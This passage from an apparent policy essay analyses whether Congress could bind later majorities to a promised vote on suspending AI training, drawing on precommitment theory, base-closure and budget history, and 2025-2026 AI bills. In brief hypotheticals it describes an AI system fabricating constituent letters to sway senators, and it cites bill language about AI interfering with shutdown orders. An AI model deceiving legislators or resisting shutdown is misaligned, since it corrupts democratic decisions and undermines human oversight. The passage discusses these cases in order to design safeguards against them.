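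A court also had to be willing to act, and someone had to be able to bring the case in time. Trethowan sued before the governor approved the bills, so the judges could stop ministers from taking the next step without striking down an enacted law. Dixon thought a British court would also find it easiest to intervene at this stage.

The limit also had to cover every practical way of reaching the result it restricted. Section 7A covered both the abolition of the Council and its own repeal. The British two-thirds rule covered only one kind of motion, and a two-thirds vote could delete the Hungarian four-fifths rule. Better drafting can help close these gaps, but it would not have saved the British rule unless judges were also prepared to hold a later Act invalid.

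Even a limit that meets all these conditions restrains only majorities below its threshold. Fidesz's laws would have blocked a government with 132 seats, but they did not stop one with a few more.

Congress could not copy section 7A for the AI emergency law by passing a statute, because the only higher law that could support the requirement is the Constitution, which leaves each chamber in charge of its own proceedings. The foreign cases also concern a different kind of promise from one to hold a vote. The Australian courts stopped a government from completing a change in the law, and nobody asked them to make a parliament vote. Hungary came closest with its budget deadline, under which members could lose their seats if they failed to pass a budget.

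## Should a majority that has changed its mind be bound by an earlier one?

Even if Congress could stop later majorities from canceling the vote promised in the AI emergency law, it would still have to decide whether to do so. The members who wanted to cancel the vote would have won their own elections, and they might know more about AI than the members who promised it.

### What a binding promise makes possible

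People who deal with a government often have to act first and trust it to do its part later. A lender, for example, will accept a lower interest rate if it knows the next government can't easily refuse to repay. Posner and Vermeule put this first among six advantages of letting legislatures entrench laws.

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, borrows an example from two economists of a promise nobody believes. A government wants to keep people off a flood plain, so its policy is to build no dams there. Builders expect it to give in once enough families have moved in, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. AI companies might treat the emergency law the same way. If their managers expected Congress to avoid the vote, they would have little reason to prepare for a suspension, and a half-finished training run would become an argument against suspending.

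Legislators also need to make promises to each other. Posner and Vermeule give the example of closing military bases. Every member may agree that some bases should close, but each expects to give in when voters at home demand that their own base stay open. They can all do better by committing themselves before anyone knows which bases are on the list.

The same reasoning applies to pressure a legislature can foresee. Levinson mentions the common argument that a constitution should protect civil liberties in advance, because frightened governments give them up in wartime. In the AI example, the pressure might come from investors and employers who would lose money if training stopped. Members may judge more fairly before they know who those people are.

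A modest version of this argument is enough for the emergency law, because the law commits later members to a public vote, not to a suspension.

Posner and Vermeule add that a legislature without the power to entrench may find worse ways to constrain its successors. A Congress that wants to convince an enemy of its resolve could protect a large military budget from cuts, or station troops abroad, knowing that bringing them home would hurt a later government politically. The later government might prefer the protected budget. Similarly, a Congress that could not guarantee a vote on suspending AI training might let an agency order the suspension without a vote.

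### The objection from majority rule

Levinson notes that a commitment can also benefit some people at the expense of others. A party about to lose power may describe its favorite policy as a promise the whole country has made. Opponents of entrenchment think this is what usually happens.

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a 1789 letter, Jefferson used a table of deaths to set his 19-year limit on laws. Half of the people over 21 alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and the survivors could then no longer claim to be a majority of the society that made the law. Jefferson also considered whether the power of repeal made an expiry date unnecessary. He thought it did not, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often keep a majority from using that power.

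That argument counts against every old statute, including the ones nobody wants to repeal. The law professor Michael Klarman makes a narrower objection, which Posner and Vermeule quote and dispute. Klarman accepts that a majority cannot govern the present without affecting the future, but he objects when it tries to control the future in ways it does not need for governing now, because "present majorities rule themselves". By that test, a Congress may build a dam that will last a century, but it may not forbid later Congresses to demolish it.

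The test is not always clear, because controlling the future is sometimes part of governing now. A government that wants a cheap loan today, for example, can get it only by limiting what its successors may do. The emergency law is harder to defend this way, because it does nothing until a certificate arrives, perhaps years later, and its main present benefit is that companies might plan more carefully.

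Posner and Vermeule also doubt that there is always a majority to obey. Suppose Congress is split into three equal groups and has three options: suspend training, require companies to report on it, or do nothing.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suspend | Report | Nothing |
| B | Report | Nothing | Suspend |
| C | Nothing | Suspend | Report |

Two groups out of three prefer suspending to reporting, two prefer reporting to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to suspending. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes and on who sets it. This is a good reason to settle procedures before a dispute begins, but a weak reason to forbid repeal, because a single yes-or-no vote always produces a majority unless it is tied.

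Another objection is that a later majority has had time to learn. Posner and Vermeule answer that the harm from ignoring new information varies, and that a legislature should weigh it against the benefits of commitment in each case. With AI that harm could be great, since a definition of danger written in 2026 may make little sense in 2030. This would be a strong argument against an entrenched suspension but a weaker one against a promised vote, because members who think the definition is out of date can vote no.

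The best account of majority rule is that it protects the equal standing of people who disagree. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that counting every vote equally is a way of respecting persons. Under a two-thirds requirement, votes no longer count equally. If 34 senators can keep a law that 66 want to repeal, each vote to keep it counts about as much as two votes to repeal it.

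### Should repeal take as many votes as passage?

Rappaport and McGinnis think the Constitution forbids entrenching statutes, but they propose a test, called symmetric entrenchment, for when it would be desirable. A law may deserve protection by a supermajority only if the legislature enacted it under the same supermajority rule. A bare majority that demands two-thirds for repeal is protecting its own preferences. If the law needed two-thirds to pass, its sponsors had to satisfy many more people, which should make it a better law. They think this improvement compensates for the added danger of being unable to repeal a mistake.

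Rappaport and McGinnis refer to the rule under which a law passes, so the emergency law does not meet their two-thirds requirement, even though it won more than two-thirds of the votes in both the House (300) and the Senate (70). It needed only 218 votes in the House, which left its sponsors 82 to spare. Some members may have voted yes because the law was popular and would pass anyway, or because they assumed that Congress could drop it later. Under a two-thirds rule, the sponsors could have lost only ten votes in the House and three in the Senate. They would probably have had to offer doubtful members something, such as a narrower definition of the danger.

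A Congress that wanted to meet the test could set a two-thirds threshold for passing the bill before voting on it, and tell members that cancelling the expedited vote would also take two-thirds. Some of the 300 might then vote against the bill.

Two of the foreign examples suggest that even a law that passes the test may not deserve protection. New Zealand's 60% clause for water was symmetric, but Parliament adopted it with little scrutiny. In Hungary, Fidesz had the two-thirds majority it demanded of later governments, but partly because of the electoral system's seat bonus. A supermajority improves a law when its members come from different political camps and have read the bill. In a closely divided Congress, 300 votes would have to include many members of both parties, and that shared support would be better evidence that the emergency law deserves protection than the percentage alone.

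### Who is tied to the mast?

Defenders of binding rules often compare a legislature with Ulysses. In the *Odyssey*, he knows that the Sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths, but he wants to hear it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

Writers have long applied the story of Ulysses and the Sirens to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who thought that kings follow Ulysses when they tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Elster had already done more than anyone to popularize the comparison. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) was about people who distrust their future selves and limit their own choices in advance, and it suggested that a society does something similar when it adopts a constitution.

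By 2000 he doubted it. He credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that, in politics, people try to bind others, not themselves. Many past cases of entrenchment support Seip. The conservatives who protected the upper house of New South Wales in 1929 were thinking of a future Labor government. The emergency law is a mixed case. Some of the 300 representatives would still be in office when the certificate arrived, so they would partly be binding themselves. But they would also bind the 135 who voted no and members not yet elected.

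In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) argues that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If that is right, Elster's doubt does not show that constitutions fail to commit anyone, but defenders of constitutions need a justification other than consent, because the people they bind were never asked for it.

### Holmes and Waldron

Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people now. He answers that some limits make it possible to act. A crowd cannot decide anything until it has agreed on how to decide, and it will get nowhere if the losers of each vote can reopen that question. Similarly, the rule that bishops move diagonally takes no freedom away from chess players, because without such rules they would have no game to play.

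Waldron replied in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998). Kis (2009) sets out Waldron's reply in detail in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* before challenging it. Waldron separates agreeing on a procedure from precommitment proper, in which people try to rule out particular decisions. Holmes's argument supports the first but has little bearing on the second. A country needs some way of making laws, but that doesn't mean its laws must ban changes to the pension rules.

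Waldron then attacks the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses is one man who knows he will briefly lose his mind, knows which of his decisions is the sane one, and will be grateful afterwards. A legislature contains many people who disagree in good faith, and when the majority changes, it is usually because more of them now hold the other view, not because anyone has gone mad. Calling the earlier majority's opinion the true will of the country and the later one a fit of passion means taking the earlier majority's side.

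He also objects to the role of whoever enforces the commitment. Ulysses' crew had one precise instruction, but judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, so their own judgment replaces that of the people they are supposed to serve. The expert body in the AI example would have the same problem, because it would have to decide whether the danger defined in the statute had arrived.

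Kis accepts both differences but thinks people can have good reason to bind themselves even if they will never act irrationally. One procedure may be more likely than another to produce good decisions, and a group can commit itself to the better one without implying that anyone's judgment will later fail. He uses this argument to defend elected legislatures as well as constitutional courts, since representatives also use their own judgment and may make decisions that most citizens disagree with.

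This suits a promised vote better than a ban on repeal. The emergency law sets a procedure, not the outcome, so Waldron's objection to ruling out decisions barely applies. The law's supporters still have to show that the procedure is good. A fixed text and a ten-day limit would stop leaders from keeping the question from a vote, but they might also rush members into a bad decision.

### How does manipulation differ from persuasion?

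Waldron assumes that the later majority disagrees in good faith. Estlund (2000) points out that Waldron's theory therefore has to separate disagreements that deserve respect from those that don't, and that it is difficult to decide where one kind ends and the other begins. Disagreement from a majority produced by manipulation seems a good candidate for the kind that doesn't deserve respect.

Philosophers usually begin with rational persuasion, in which one person gives another reasons and leaves that person to weigh them. They agree that manipulation interferes with the weighing but disagree about how. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposes that manipulators try to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulators themselves consider right. On this account, a lobbyist who spreads a false claim while believing it is mistaken but has not manipulated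 anyone. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) emphasizes concealment, counting an influence as manipulative when it works on people's weaknesses without their noticing. Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) uses a wider definition, based on whether the influence sufficiently engages people's ability to reflect, which an openly emotional advertisement may fail to do.

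Suppose 51 senators now want to cancel the vote on suspending AI training, and three of them changed their minds this week. The first read a company's published estimate of what a suspension would cost. That is persuasion on any of these accounts, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. The second received four thousand letters from constituents, most of whom an AI system had invented. A donor privately called the third and threatened to fund a challenger at the next election. Many philosophers would call the donor's threat coercion rather than manipulation, because the senator fully understood it.

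A manipulated majority here means one whose members would not hold their position without deception or covert pressure. If the letters or the donor decided the matter, the 51 senators were such a majority. Klarman's principle would then give their decision little support, since somebody else was ruling through them. The story of Ulysses also fits them better, because the Sirens were not honestly disagreeing with him.

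The senator who believed the forged letters is sincere, would deny having been fooled, and would argue for cancelling the vote with the same conviction as the one who read the cost estimate. Colleagues therefore cannot tell from a senator's good faith whether a belief came from a forged letter.

### Who would decide which majority was manipulated?

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. Circe had told Ulysses what would happen, and the wax in the crew's ears protected them from the song. No member of a legislature has that kind of protection, so if AI systems can deceive the senators who want to cancel the vote, they can also deceive the others.

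In a real dispute, supporters of a suspension would point to the letters from invented constituents. Opponents would answer that the expert body relied on a test designed to produce alarming results, and that safety groups had frightened members with videos of disasters that never happened. Both sides might be partly right. To settle the matter, someone would have to work out what each senator would have thought without the letters or the videos, which the senators themselves might not know.

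The earlier majority might also have been the manipulated one. Spinoza's other example of a binding law, the Persian one in the Book of Daniel, is a poor one for defenders of entrenchment. Officials who envied Daniel and knew he would keep praying persuaded King Darius to ban prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days. When Darius understood the trap, he tried to save Daniel, but the officials reminded him that he could not change his own decree, and Daniel went to the lions. The rule against repeal protected a decision the officials had obtained by trickery.

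Georgia voters replaced a legislature that had been bribed to sell land, but under *Fletcher v. Peck* the new legislature could not cancel the sale because it counted as a contract. If ordinary laws were equally hard to cancel, a corrupt majority would need to win only once to bind later majorities.

Congress could create a body to investigate and rule on who had been manipulated. Its rulings would need to have some effect, perhaps preserving the emergency vote if the body found that deception lay behind the attempt to cancel it. That power would make its members targets. If the body had five members, deceiving or threatening three of them would be easier than swaying a majority of the Senate.

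The body would also need protection from the people it judged. A majority accused of being manipulated would have a strong reason to abolish it, refuse to appoint its members or withdraw its funding. Congress took back the Medicare board's funding and then abolished it, even though the board had made no accusations. Protecting the new body would require an entrenched law, which would again raise the question the body was supposed to answer, of why a later majority should accept such a law. Waldron's worry about the crew's discretion would apply fully, since the members would be deciding which elected representatives were thinking independently.

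### Safeguards that need no verdict

A delay can make manipulation harder without requiring anyone to prove it. Waldron thinks a delay is enough to deal with panic, because panic passes, and a delay leaves the final decision with the majority. A chamber could make any decision to cancel the AI vote take effect only after three days. In that time a reporter might discover that the constituents did not exist. The delay should apply only to cancelling the vote, not to holding it, since the purpose of the law is speed. It would do little about a false belief that lasts for months, and it would give the people spreading false beliefs three more days to do so.

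A second vote has a similar weakness. On the Venezuela resolution, two Republican senators changed sides between the first vote and the second, under pressure from the president. That pressure was mostly open, but the case shows that voting twice helps whoever makes better use of the time between votes. It therefore matters which decision requires two votes. A manipulator would have to succeed twice if cancelling the AI vote required two majorities several days apart, but would have two chances to stop the suspension if the suspension itself needed two votes.

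Disclosure deals most directly with concealment. A rule could require members to publish, within a day, a list of everyone who had contacted them about the certificate, and require companies to report any messages their AI systems had sent. Colleagues and voters could then draw their own conclusions. The donor might not make the call if the senator had to report it. Disclosure would work less well against the invented letters, because a senator who believed them would list them as real, and the sender, having already lied, might lie again when reporting. It also wouldn't stop a company from openly publishing misleading figures. Some constituents would stop writing if their names went on a public list.

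An expiry date can limit the damage from either majority. If a decision to cancel the AI vote lapsed after thirty days, those who wanted it cancelled would have to win again, and by then some of the deception might have come to light. House leaders had to keep renewing their block on tariff votes in this way, and in February 2026 they lost the vote to renew it. Thirty days may still be too long if the danger is urgent.

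Congress could also put an expiry date on the emergency law, say five years, so that an earlier majority's mistake would not last indefinitely. Jefferson favored automatic expiry, but Madison replied that the obstacles to passing laws make it risky, because a law can lapse even though most people want to keep it. In today's Senate, 41 opponents could make the emergency law lapse by filibustering its renewal. Congress could guarantee an expedited vote on the renewal, but a later majority could cancel that vote too.

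## How many people must change sides to undo each kind of commitment?

Opponents of the AI emergency law could cancel the promised vote, repeal the law, or rely on a president to veto the suspension. Counting the officials they would have to win over is a simple way to compare these routes. In the example, the law passed 300 to 135 in the House and 70 to 30 in the Senate. The count assumes that every member votes and that the original opponents stay opposed.

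Switching off the House vote takes 218 members. Chaikind and Davis (2009) note in *Medicare Trigger* that a numerical majority of either chamber can alter such a procedure. Opponents start with 135 votes, so 83 of the 300 supporters must switch sides. In the Senate, 51 votes can set a precedent that removes the fast track, so 21 of the 70 supporters must switch sides.

A repeal must pass both chambers, and the number of members who must change sides depends on whether the president supports it. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 155 representatives and 37 senators must change sides. If the president supports the repeal, 218 representatives are enough, and the Senate needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, or 51 if it has abolished the filibuster.

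| What opponents do | House votes needed | House supporters who must change | Senate votes needed | Senate supporters who must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the House vote | 218 | 83 | None | None |
| Remove the Senate fast track | None | None | 51 | 21 |
| Repeal with the president's support, no filibuster | 218 | 83 | 51 | 21 |
| Repeal with the president's support, despite a filibuster | 218 | 83 | 60 | 30 |
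| Repeal over a veto | 290 | 155 | 67 | 37 |

A vice president who sides with the opponents can break a tie, which saves them one senator wherever the table gives 51.

Opponents can avoid the vote without repealing the law. The House can cancel the vote after 83 people change sides, while repealing the law over a veto would take 192.

Opponents of the law might not need to stop the vote. Suppose all 370 supporters of the law also vote to suspend training, and the president vetoes the suspension. The veto stands if 34 senators back it. The opponents already have 30, so only four senators must change sides.

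### What the count leaves out

Party leaders can make these numbers much easier or harder to reach. If the House majority's leaders want to keep the vote, 218 members who want to cancel it have no quick way to bring a special rule to the floor. If the leaders want to cancel the vote, they can put the cancellation in the rule for an unrelated bill, as they did with tariffs. Members can then vote with their party for the rule without changing their minds about AI. Winning over the Speaker may help opponents of the vote more than winning over dozens of other members.

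The count also treats members as if they decided one at a time, but an election can replace many of the 300 supporters at once without persuading any of them. Absences can also change the numbers needed.

Some votes are also harder to cast than others. Supporting an obscure procedural resolution may be easier for a representative than defending a veto during an emergency would be for a senator. The figures are therefore best for comparing designs, and they don't predict how likely each one is to fail.

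### What happens if nobody votes

The default outcome changes these numbers more than any deadline does. As written, the emergency law requires Congress to approve a suspension, so training continues if Congress does nothing. Congress could reverse this default so that, once the expert body issued its certificate, the 90-day suspension would begin on the tenth day unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution of disapproval.

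Under the original version, House leaders who dislike the suspension can stop it by refusing to hold a vote. Under the reversed version, the suspension begins if no vote is held. To stop it, the leaders would have to pass a resolution in both chambers and override any presidential veto. *INS v. Chadha* makes the suspension harder to stop, because one chamber can't cancel it alone.

The next table gives the smallest number of supporters who must change sides to stop the suspension by legislative means. The counts are again based on the assumptions that everyone who voted for the law favors suspending training and that senators cannot filibuster a disapproval resolution.

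| Design | President favors the suspension | President opposes the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension needs approval | 21 senators | 4 senators |
| Suspension begins unless Congress disapproves | 155 representatives and 37 senators | 83 representatives and 21 senators |

The reversed version, which contains no clause against repeal, is hard to undo because opponents must now pass a law. Congress could strengthen it by denying disapproval resolutions a fast track. Opponents would then need 60 senators to end a filibuster, so 30 supporters would have to change sides instead of 21.

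The change also gives the expert body more power, because its certificate would trigger a suspension, not just a deadline for a vote.

### How Congress closed military bases

Congress used a default like this to close military bases, which members were reluctant to close one by one. A 1977 law had required long studies before any major closure and let opponents challenge those studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law effectively stopped the Defense Department from closing large bases in the United States.

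After a first round of closures under a 1988 law, Congress passed the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990. It used the Act for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and amended it for another in 2005. Each round worked as follows:

1. The secretary of defense sent a list of proposed closures to an independent commission.
2. The commission could remove bases from the list or add others before sending it to the president.
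3. The president could accept the whole list or return it for changes. If the president did not send a list to Congress in time, the round ended.
4. Congress had 45 days, or until its session ended if that came first, to enact a joint resolution rejecting the entire list. Otherwise the Defense Department had to start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

The Act gave opponents a complete expedited procedure for getting a vote, but they still had to win that vote. Under the text reprinted by the U.S. House of Representatives, a committee lost control of a disapproval resolution after 20 days, and any member could move to bring it to the floor. The Act limited debate to two hours and banned amendments.

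They never came close. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) lists five votes on disapproval resolutions across the five rounds:

| Year | Chamber | Votes to reject the list | Votes against rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate | 12 | 83 |
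| 1995 | House | 75 | 343 |
| 2005 | House | 85 | 324 |

Congress had to accept or reject the whole list, so members with a threatened base could not remove just that base, and members whose bases were not on the list had little reason to help them. Even if a majority had voted to reject the list, the president would probably have vetoed the resolution, since he had just approved the list.

In September 2005 the House used its power over its own rules to let only the majority leader, or someone the leader chose, call up a disapproval resolution. The House voted the next month anyway, but if the leader had refused, the closures would have gone ahead. By contrast, when the House removed the deadline for the Colombia trade agreement, the agreement could not take effect.

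Posner and Vermeule call the base-closing process a weak form of entrenchment because a majority could still repeal it, but with difficulty. The five rounds designated 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025).

### Attacks before the list arrived

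Opponents had a better chance before the commission produced a list. In May 2004 the Senate rejected a two-year delay of the 2005 round by 49 votes to 47, and two days later the House voted 259 to 162 for a delay, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The White House immediately threatened a veto, according to another Congressional Research Service report (2005). With 421 members voting, an override would have needed 281 votes in the House, 22 more than the delay received.

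The commission also needed members. Trent Lott, a Mississippi Republican who had long opposed further closures, placed a hold on the nominee for chairman, Anthony Principi, and threatened holds on the others. President George W. Bush bypassed the Senate by appointing all nine commissioners while it was not in session, according to Government Executive's *Bush does end run around Congress, installs base closure panel* (2005). Otherwise, one senator might have delayed the whole round.

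The biggest weakness was that the authority for each round was temporary, and it last expired in 2006. Once Congress received a list, the bases on it would close unless Congress acted, but between rounds Congress could keep bases open by doing nothing. The Defense Department asked for another round in its budget requests for fiscal years 2013 through 2018, and Congress refused each time. Lawmakers also regularly barred the department from spending money on a new round, and in fiscal 2019 they extended the ban to planning one.

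### The automatic cuts that never happened

An automatic effect can still fail if nearly everyone who can cancel it wants to. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the president must order spending cuts when new laws on taxes and benefit programs add to the deficit. Congress does not have to vote on the cuts.

The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget agency, records the cost of new laws on two running scorecards, one spreading it over five years and the other over ten. For example, if laws passed in one session add $10 billion to deficits over five years, the agency enters $2 billion for each year on the five-year scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the budget year when the session ends, the president must order cuts large enough to offset the larger net cost. Some programs, including Social Security and Medicaid, are exempt, and Medicare can be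 cut by no more than 4%.

No president has ordered these cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws, enacted between 2010 and 2025, that excluded some or all of their effects from the scorecards. The original Act allowed some of these exclusions, such as those for emergencies. Another five laws reset the balances to zero, starting with the 2018 budget law that also abolished the Medicare payment board. Together, the exclusions and resets removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

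The largest reset came in 2025. In July, Republicans enacted a law that made the 2017 tax cuts permanent. In August, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the president would have to cut $415 billion in fiscal 2026, including $45 billion from Medicare, unless Congress intervened.

In November, Congress set both balances to zero in the law that ended a government shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* (2025) describes the provision as "quietly tucked inside" the funding deal. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported in January that, as a result, the president did not have to order any cuts. Without the reset, the first-year balance would have been $529 billion and the actual cuts up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt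 on PAYGO*.

Congress used the other method in 2026, when a large appropriations law for that fiscal year kept its own effects off both scorecards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) still showed zero balances carried over from earlier sessions.

The votes to cancel these cuts were easy to find. A majority that has just passed an expensive law does not want it to trigger automatic cuts, and neither does the president who signed it. The 2025 reset was in an ordinary funding bill, which 41 senators could have blocked. But blocking it would have prolonged the shutdown, and few opponents of the tax law wanted to cut Medicare to pay for it.

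Base closures had more reliable defenders, because each list hurt a minority of members and the president had approved it. In general, an automatic effect is safe from repeal if a majority in either chamber prefers it to cancellation, or if the president prefers it and more than a third of either chamber will vote to sustain a veto. The Pay-As-You-Go cuts had neither kind of support.

The Gramm-Rudman law of 1985 set deficit limits and required automatic cuts when Congress exceeded them. Paul Kahn, a law professor, argued that it constrained later Congresses by making it politically damaging to override. Posner and Vermeule answer that every statute does this to some extent. They call the law "pseudo-entrenchment", since an ordinary majority could raise the limits and did so several times. The Pay-As-You-Go record supports them, and it suggests that overriding a rule does little political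 damage when Congress can do it with a short clause in a long bill.

Opponents could try to end an automatic AI suspension by adding a sentence to a funding bill that Congress had to pass. Members who would never vote openly to resume training might still vote for that bill, so opponents could get the votes of 218 representatives and 60 senators without changing that many minds about AI.

### Giving the power to an agency

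Congress could also let an agency order the suspension. Levinson and Sachs describe such delegation as a common way to protect a policy from later majorities. By one account they cite, Democrats supported the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 because they expected to lose the presidency. The Act's required steps would slow a Republican president who wanted to undo their regulations.

Taking the agency's power away by statute would require the same votes as any other repeal. If the agency issued a rule, Congress could cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which has an expedited procedure in the Senate. With the president's support, 83 representatives and 21 senators would have to change sides.

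Defeating the agency takes far fewer people if the president appoints a director who never uses its power. Courts sometimes order an agency to perform a clear duty, but they usually let it decide when to enforce the law. If a board runs the agency, the president can also deny it a quorum by leaving seats empty. The Medicare payment board never had any members. If the president does make nominations, 51 senators can reject them.

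Congress can also withhold the agency's money. If the agency depends on annual appropriations, its funding runs out unless both chambers and the president renew it. A House majority can refuse, and so can 41 senators by filibustering. Only 11 of the law's 70 Senate supporters would have to change sides to reach 41, but blocking the money would usually mean holding up a much larger spending bill. Congress could protect the agency's funding by giving it its own income, as the Federal Reserve has, but a hostile director could still refuse to act.

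### Contracts and treaties

The government could sign contracts promising to compensate AI companies that prepare for a suspension. As in *Winstar*, Congress could still drop the plan if it was willing to pay damages.

A government's promise to impose a suspension protects the policy only if the other party wants to enforce it. A company that dislikes suspensions would release the government from the promise, so an authorized official and a company executive could end it by agreement. A better partner would be a firm that had built monitoring equipment and would lose money without the policy. Even then, the damages might be small compared with what AI companies would gain by continuing to train.

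A treaty starts with broader support because two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. If all 100 senators voted, the emergency law's 70 supporters would be three more than the 67 needed. Levinson and Sachs discuss the Basel Accords, in which the Federal Reserve and other central banks agreed on minimum capital for banks. Weakening those rules would require overcoming an independent agency and breaking an international agreement.

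Congress can pass a law that conflicts with a treaty. The closest American example Posner and Vermeule found of an entrenching treaty was one with an Indian tribe. Repealing it required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress passed a statute that violated the treaty, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court refused to strike the statute down.

The easiest way out of a treaty is for the president to withdraw. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Opponents of an AI treaty might therefore need to persuade only the president, although other governments could respond by dropping their own limits.

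### State laws and a constitutional amendment

If several states passed their own suspension laws, repealing the federal law would not remove them. Opponents would have to win in each state or persuade Congress to override all the state laws at once. Congress could do this because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, but 83 representatives, 30 senators and the president would have to change sides. Fewer votes may be enough where a state's rules depend on federal permission. For example, Congress canceled California's vehicle emission waivers with 51 or fewer votes in the Senate.

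A company may be able to escape such a law without any official changing sides, by moving its training to a state that doesn't have one.

A constitutional amendment is the hardest device to repeal, because repeal requires another amendment, which 38 states must ratify. But officials can fail to carry an amendment out. The Constitution requires Congress to divide House seats among the states by population, using a census taken every ten years. After the 1920 census, Congress passed no law to do so for most of a decade, partly because rural areas stood to lose seats, so the old division stayed in place.

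In 1929 Congress passed a law under which House seats would be redistributed among the states after a census even if Congress did nothing. An amendment requiring a vote on AI would have the same weakness as the original duty to redistribute seats, because 218 representatives could refuse to hold the vote and a court would be unlikely to order them to.

### When the default is wrong

A default that survives opposition also makes mistakes hard to reverse. The estimated one-time cost of the 2005 base closures rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion as the Defense Department carried them out. The commission that approved the list had already called the department's savings estimates "vastly overestimated". A senior defense official later acknowledged that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list but could not remove individual closures,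 and most of the extra spending came after that deadline.

Suppose the AI expert body issues a certificate because of a faulty test. If the suspension needs approval, members who notice the mistake can vote no, and training continues. If the suspension begins automatically, 83 representatives and 21 senators must change sides within ten days to stop it, and the president must agree with them. If the president stands by the certificate, the numbers rise to 155 and 37. The same numbers would protect a correct certificate from members who were wrong.

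The 90-day limit would contain the damage unless the expert body kept issuing new certificates. Congress could also let the body withdraw a certificate. Four members of a seven-member body could then correct a mistake in a day, but opponents of a justified suspension would also have to win over only four people.

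## Could an AI emergency vote survive a majority that had been manipulated against it?

The vote in the AI emergency law could probably survive an attempt to mislead members of Congress one at a time. To cancel the vote in the House, opponents would have to change the minds of more than a quarter of the law's supporters within days. Manipulating a few people, such as the president or the members of the expert body, would be easier. Someone could also use the same methods to fake an emergency.

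### The bills of 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the main American proposals on dangerous AI would guarantee Congress a vote on suspending training. Most would either let an official suspend training or stop work first and leave Congress to decide when to restart it.

The broadest emergency power is in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, or a system's unintended conduct killing ten people or doing $100 million of damage. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying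 the order could cost it $20 million a day. Congress would receive a report on the order but would not vote on it. The actions listed in the bill apply to systems already in use, not to the training of new ones.

An administration that wants to stop an AI system may not need a new law. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, because of their hacking abilities. A guaranteed vote would matter most when the administration does not want to act.

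A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause could not end until the new regulator was running, so a president who left it unstaffed would prolong the pause. Under the hypothetical emergency law, leaving the expert body unstaffed has the opposite effect, because nobody can issue a certificate.

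The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On December 2 Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but only the president can do that under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. If a president declared an AI emergency, the Act would let members seek an expedited vote, but only on ending it.

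Sanders also drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which tries to control what later Congresses enact. It would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions, including government review of AI products before release and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. Under the last-in-time rule, a later Congress could probably end the halt with one clear sentence, without meeting the other conditions.

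The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create an Energy Department program to test AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of covered systems if this one became outdated, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill sets no deadline or fast track for that resolution, so a committee could keep the old definition by doing nothing.

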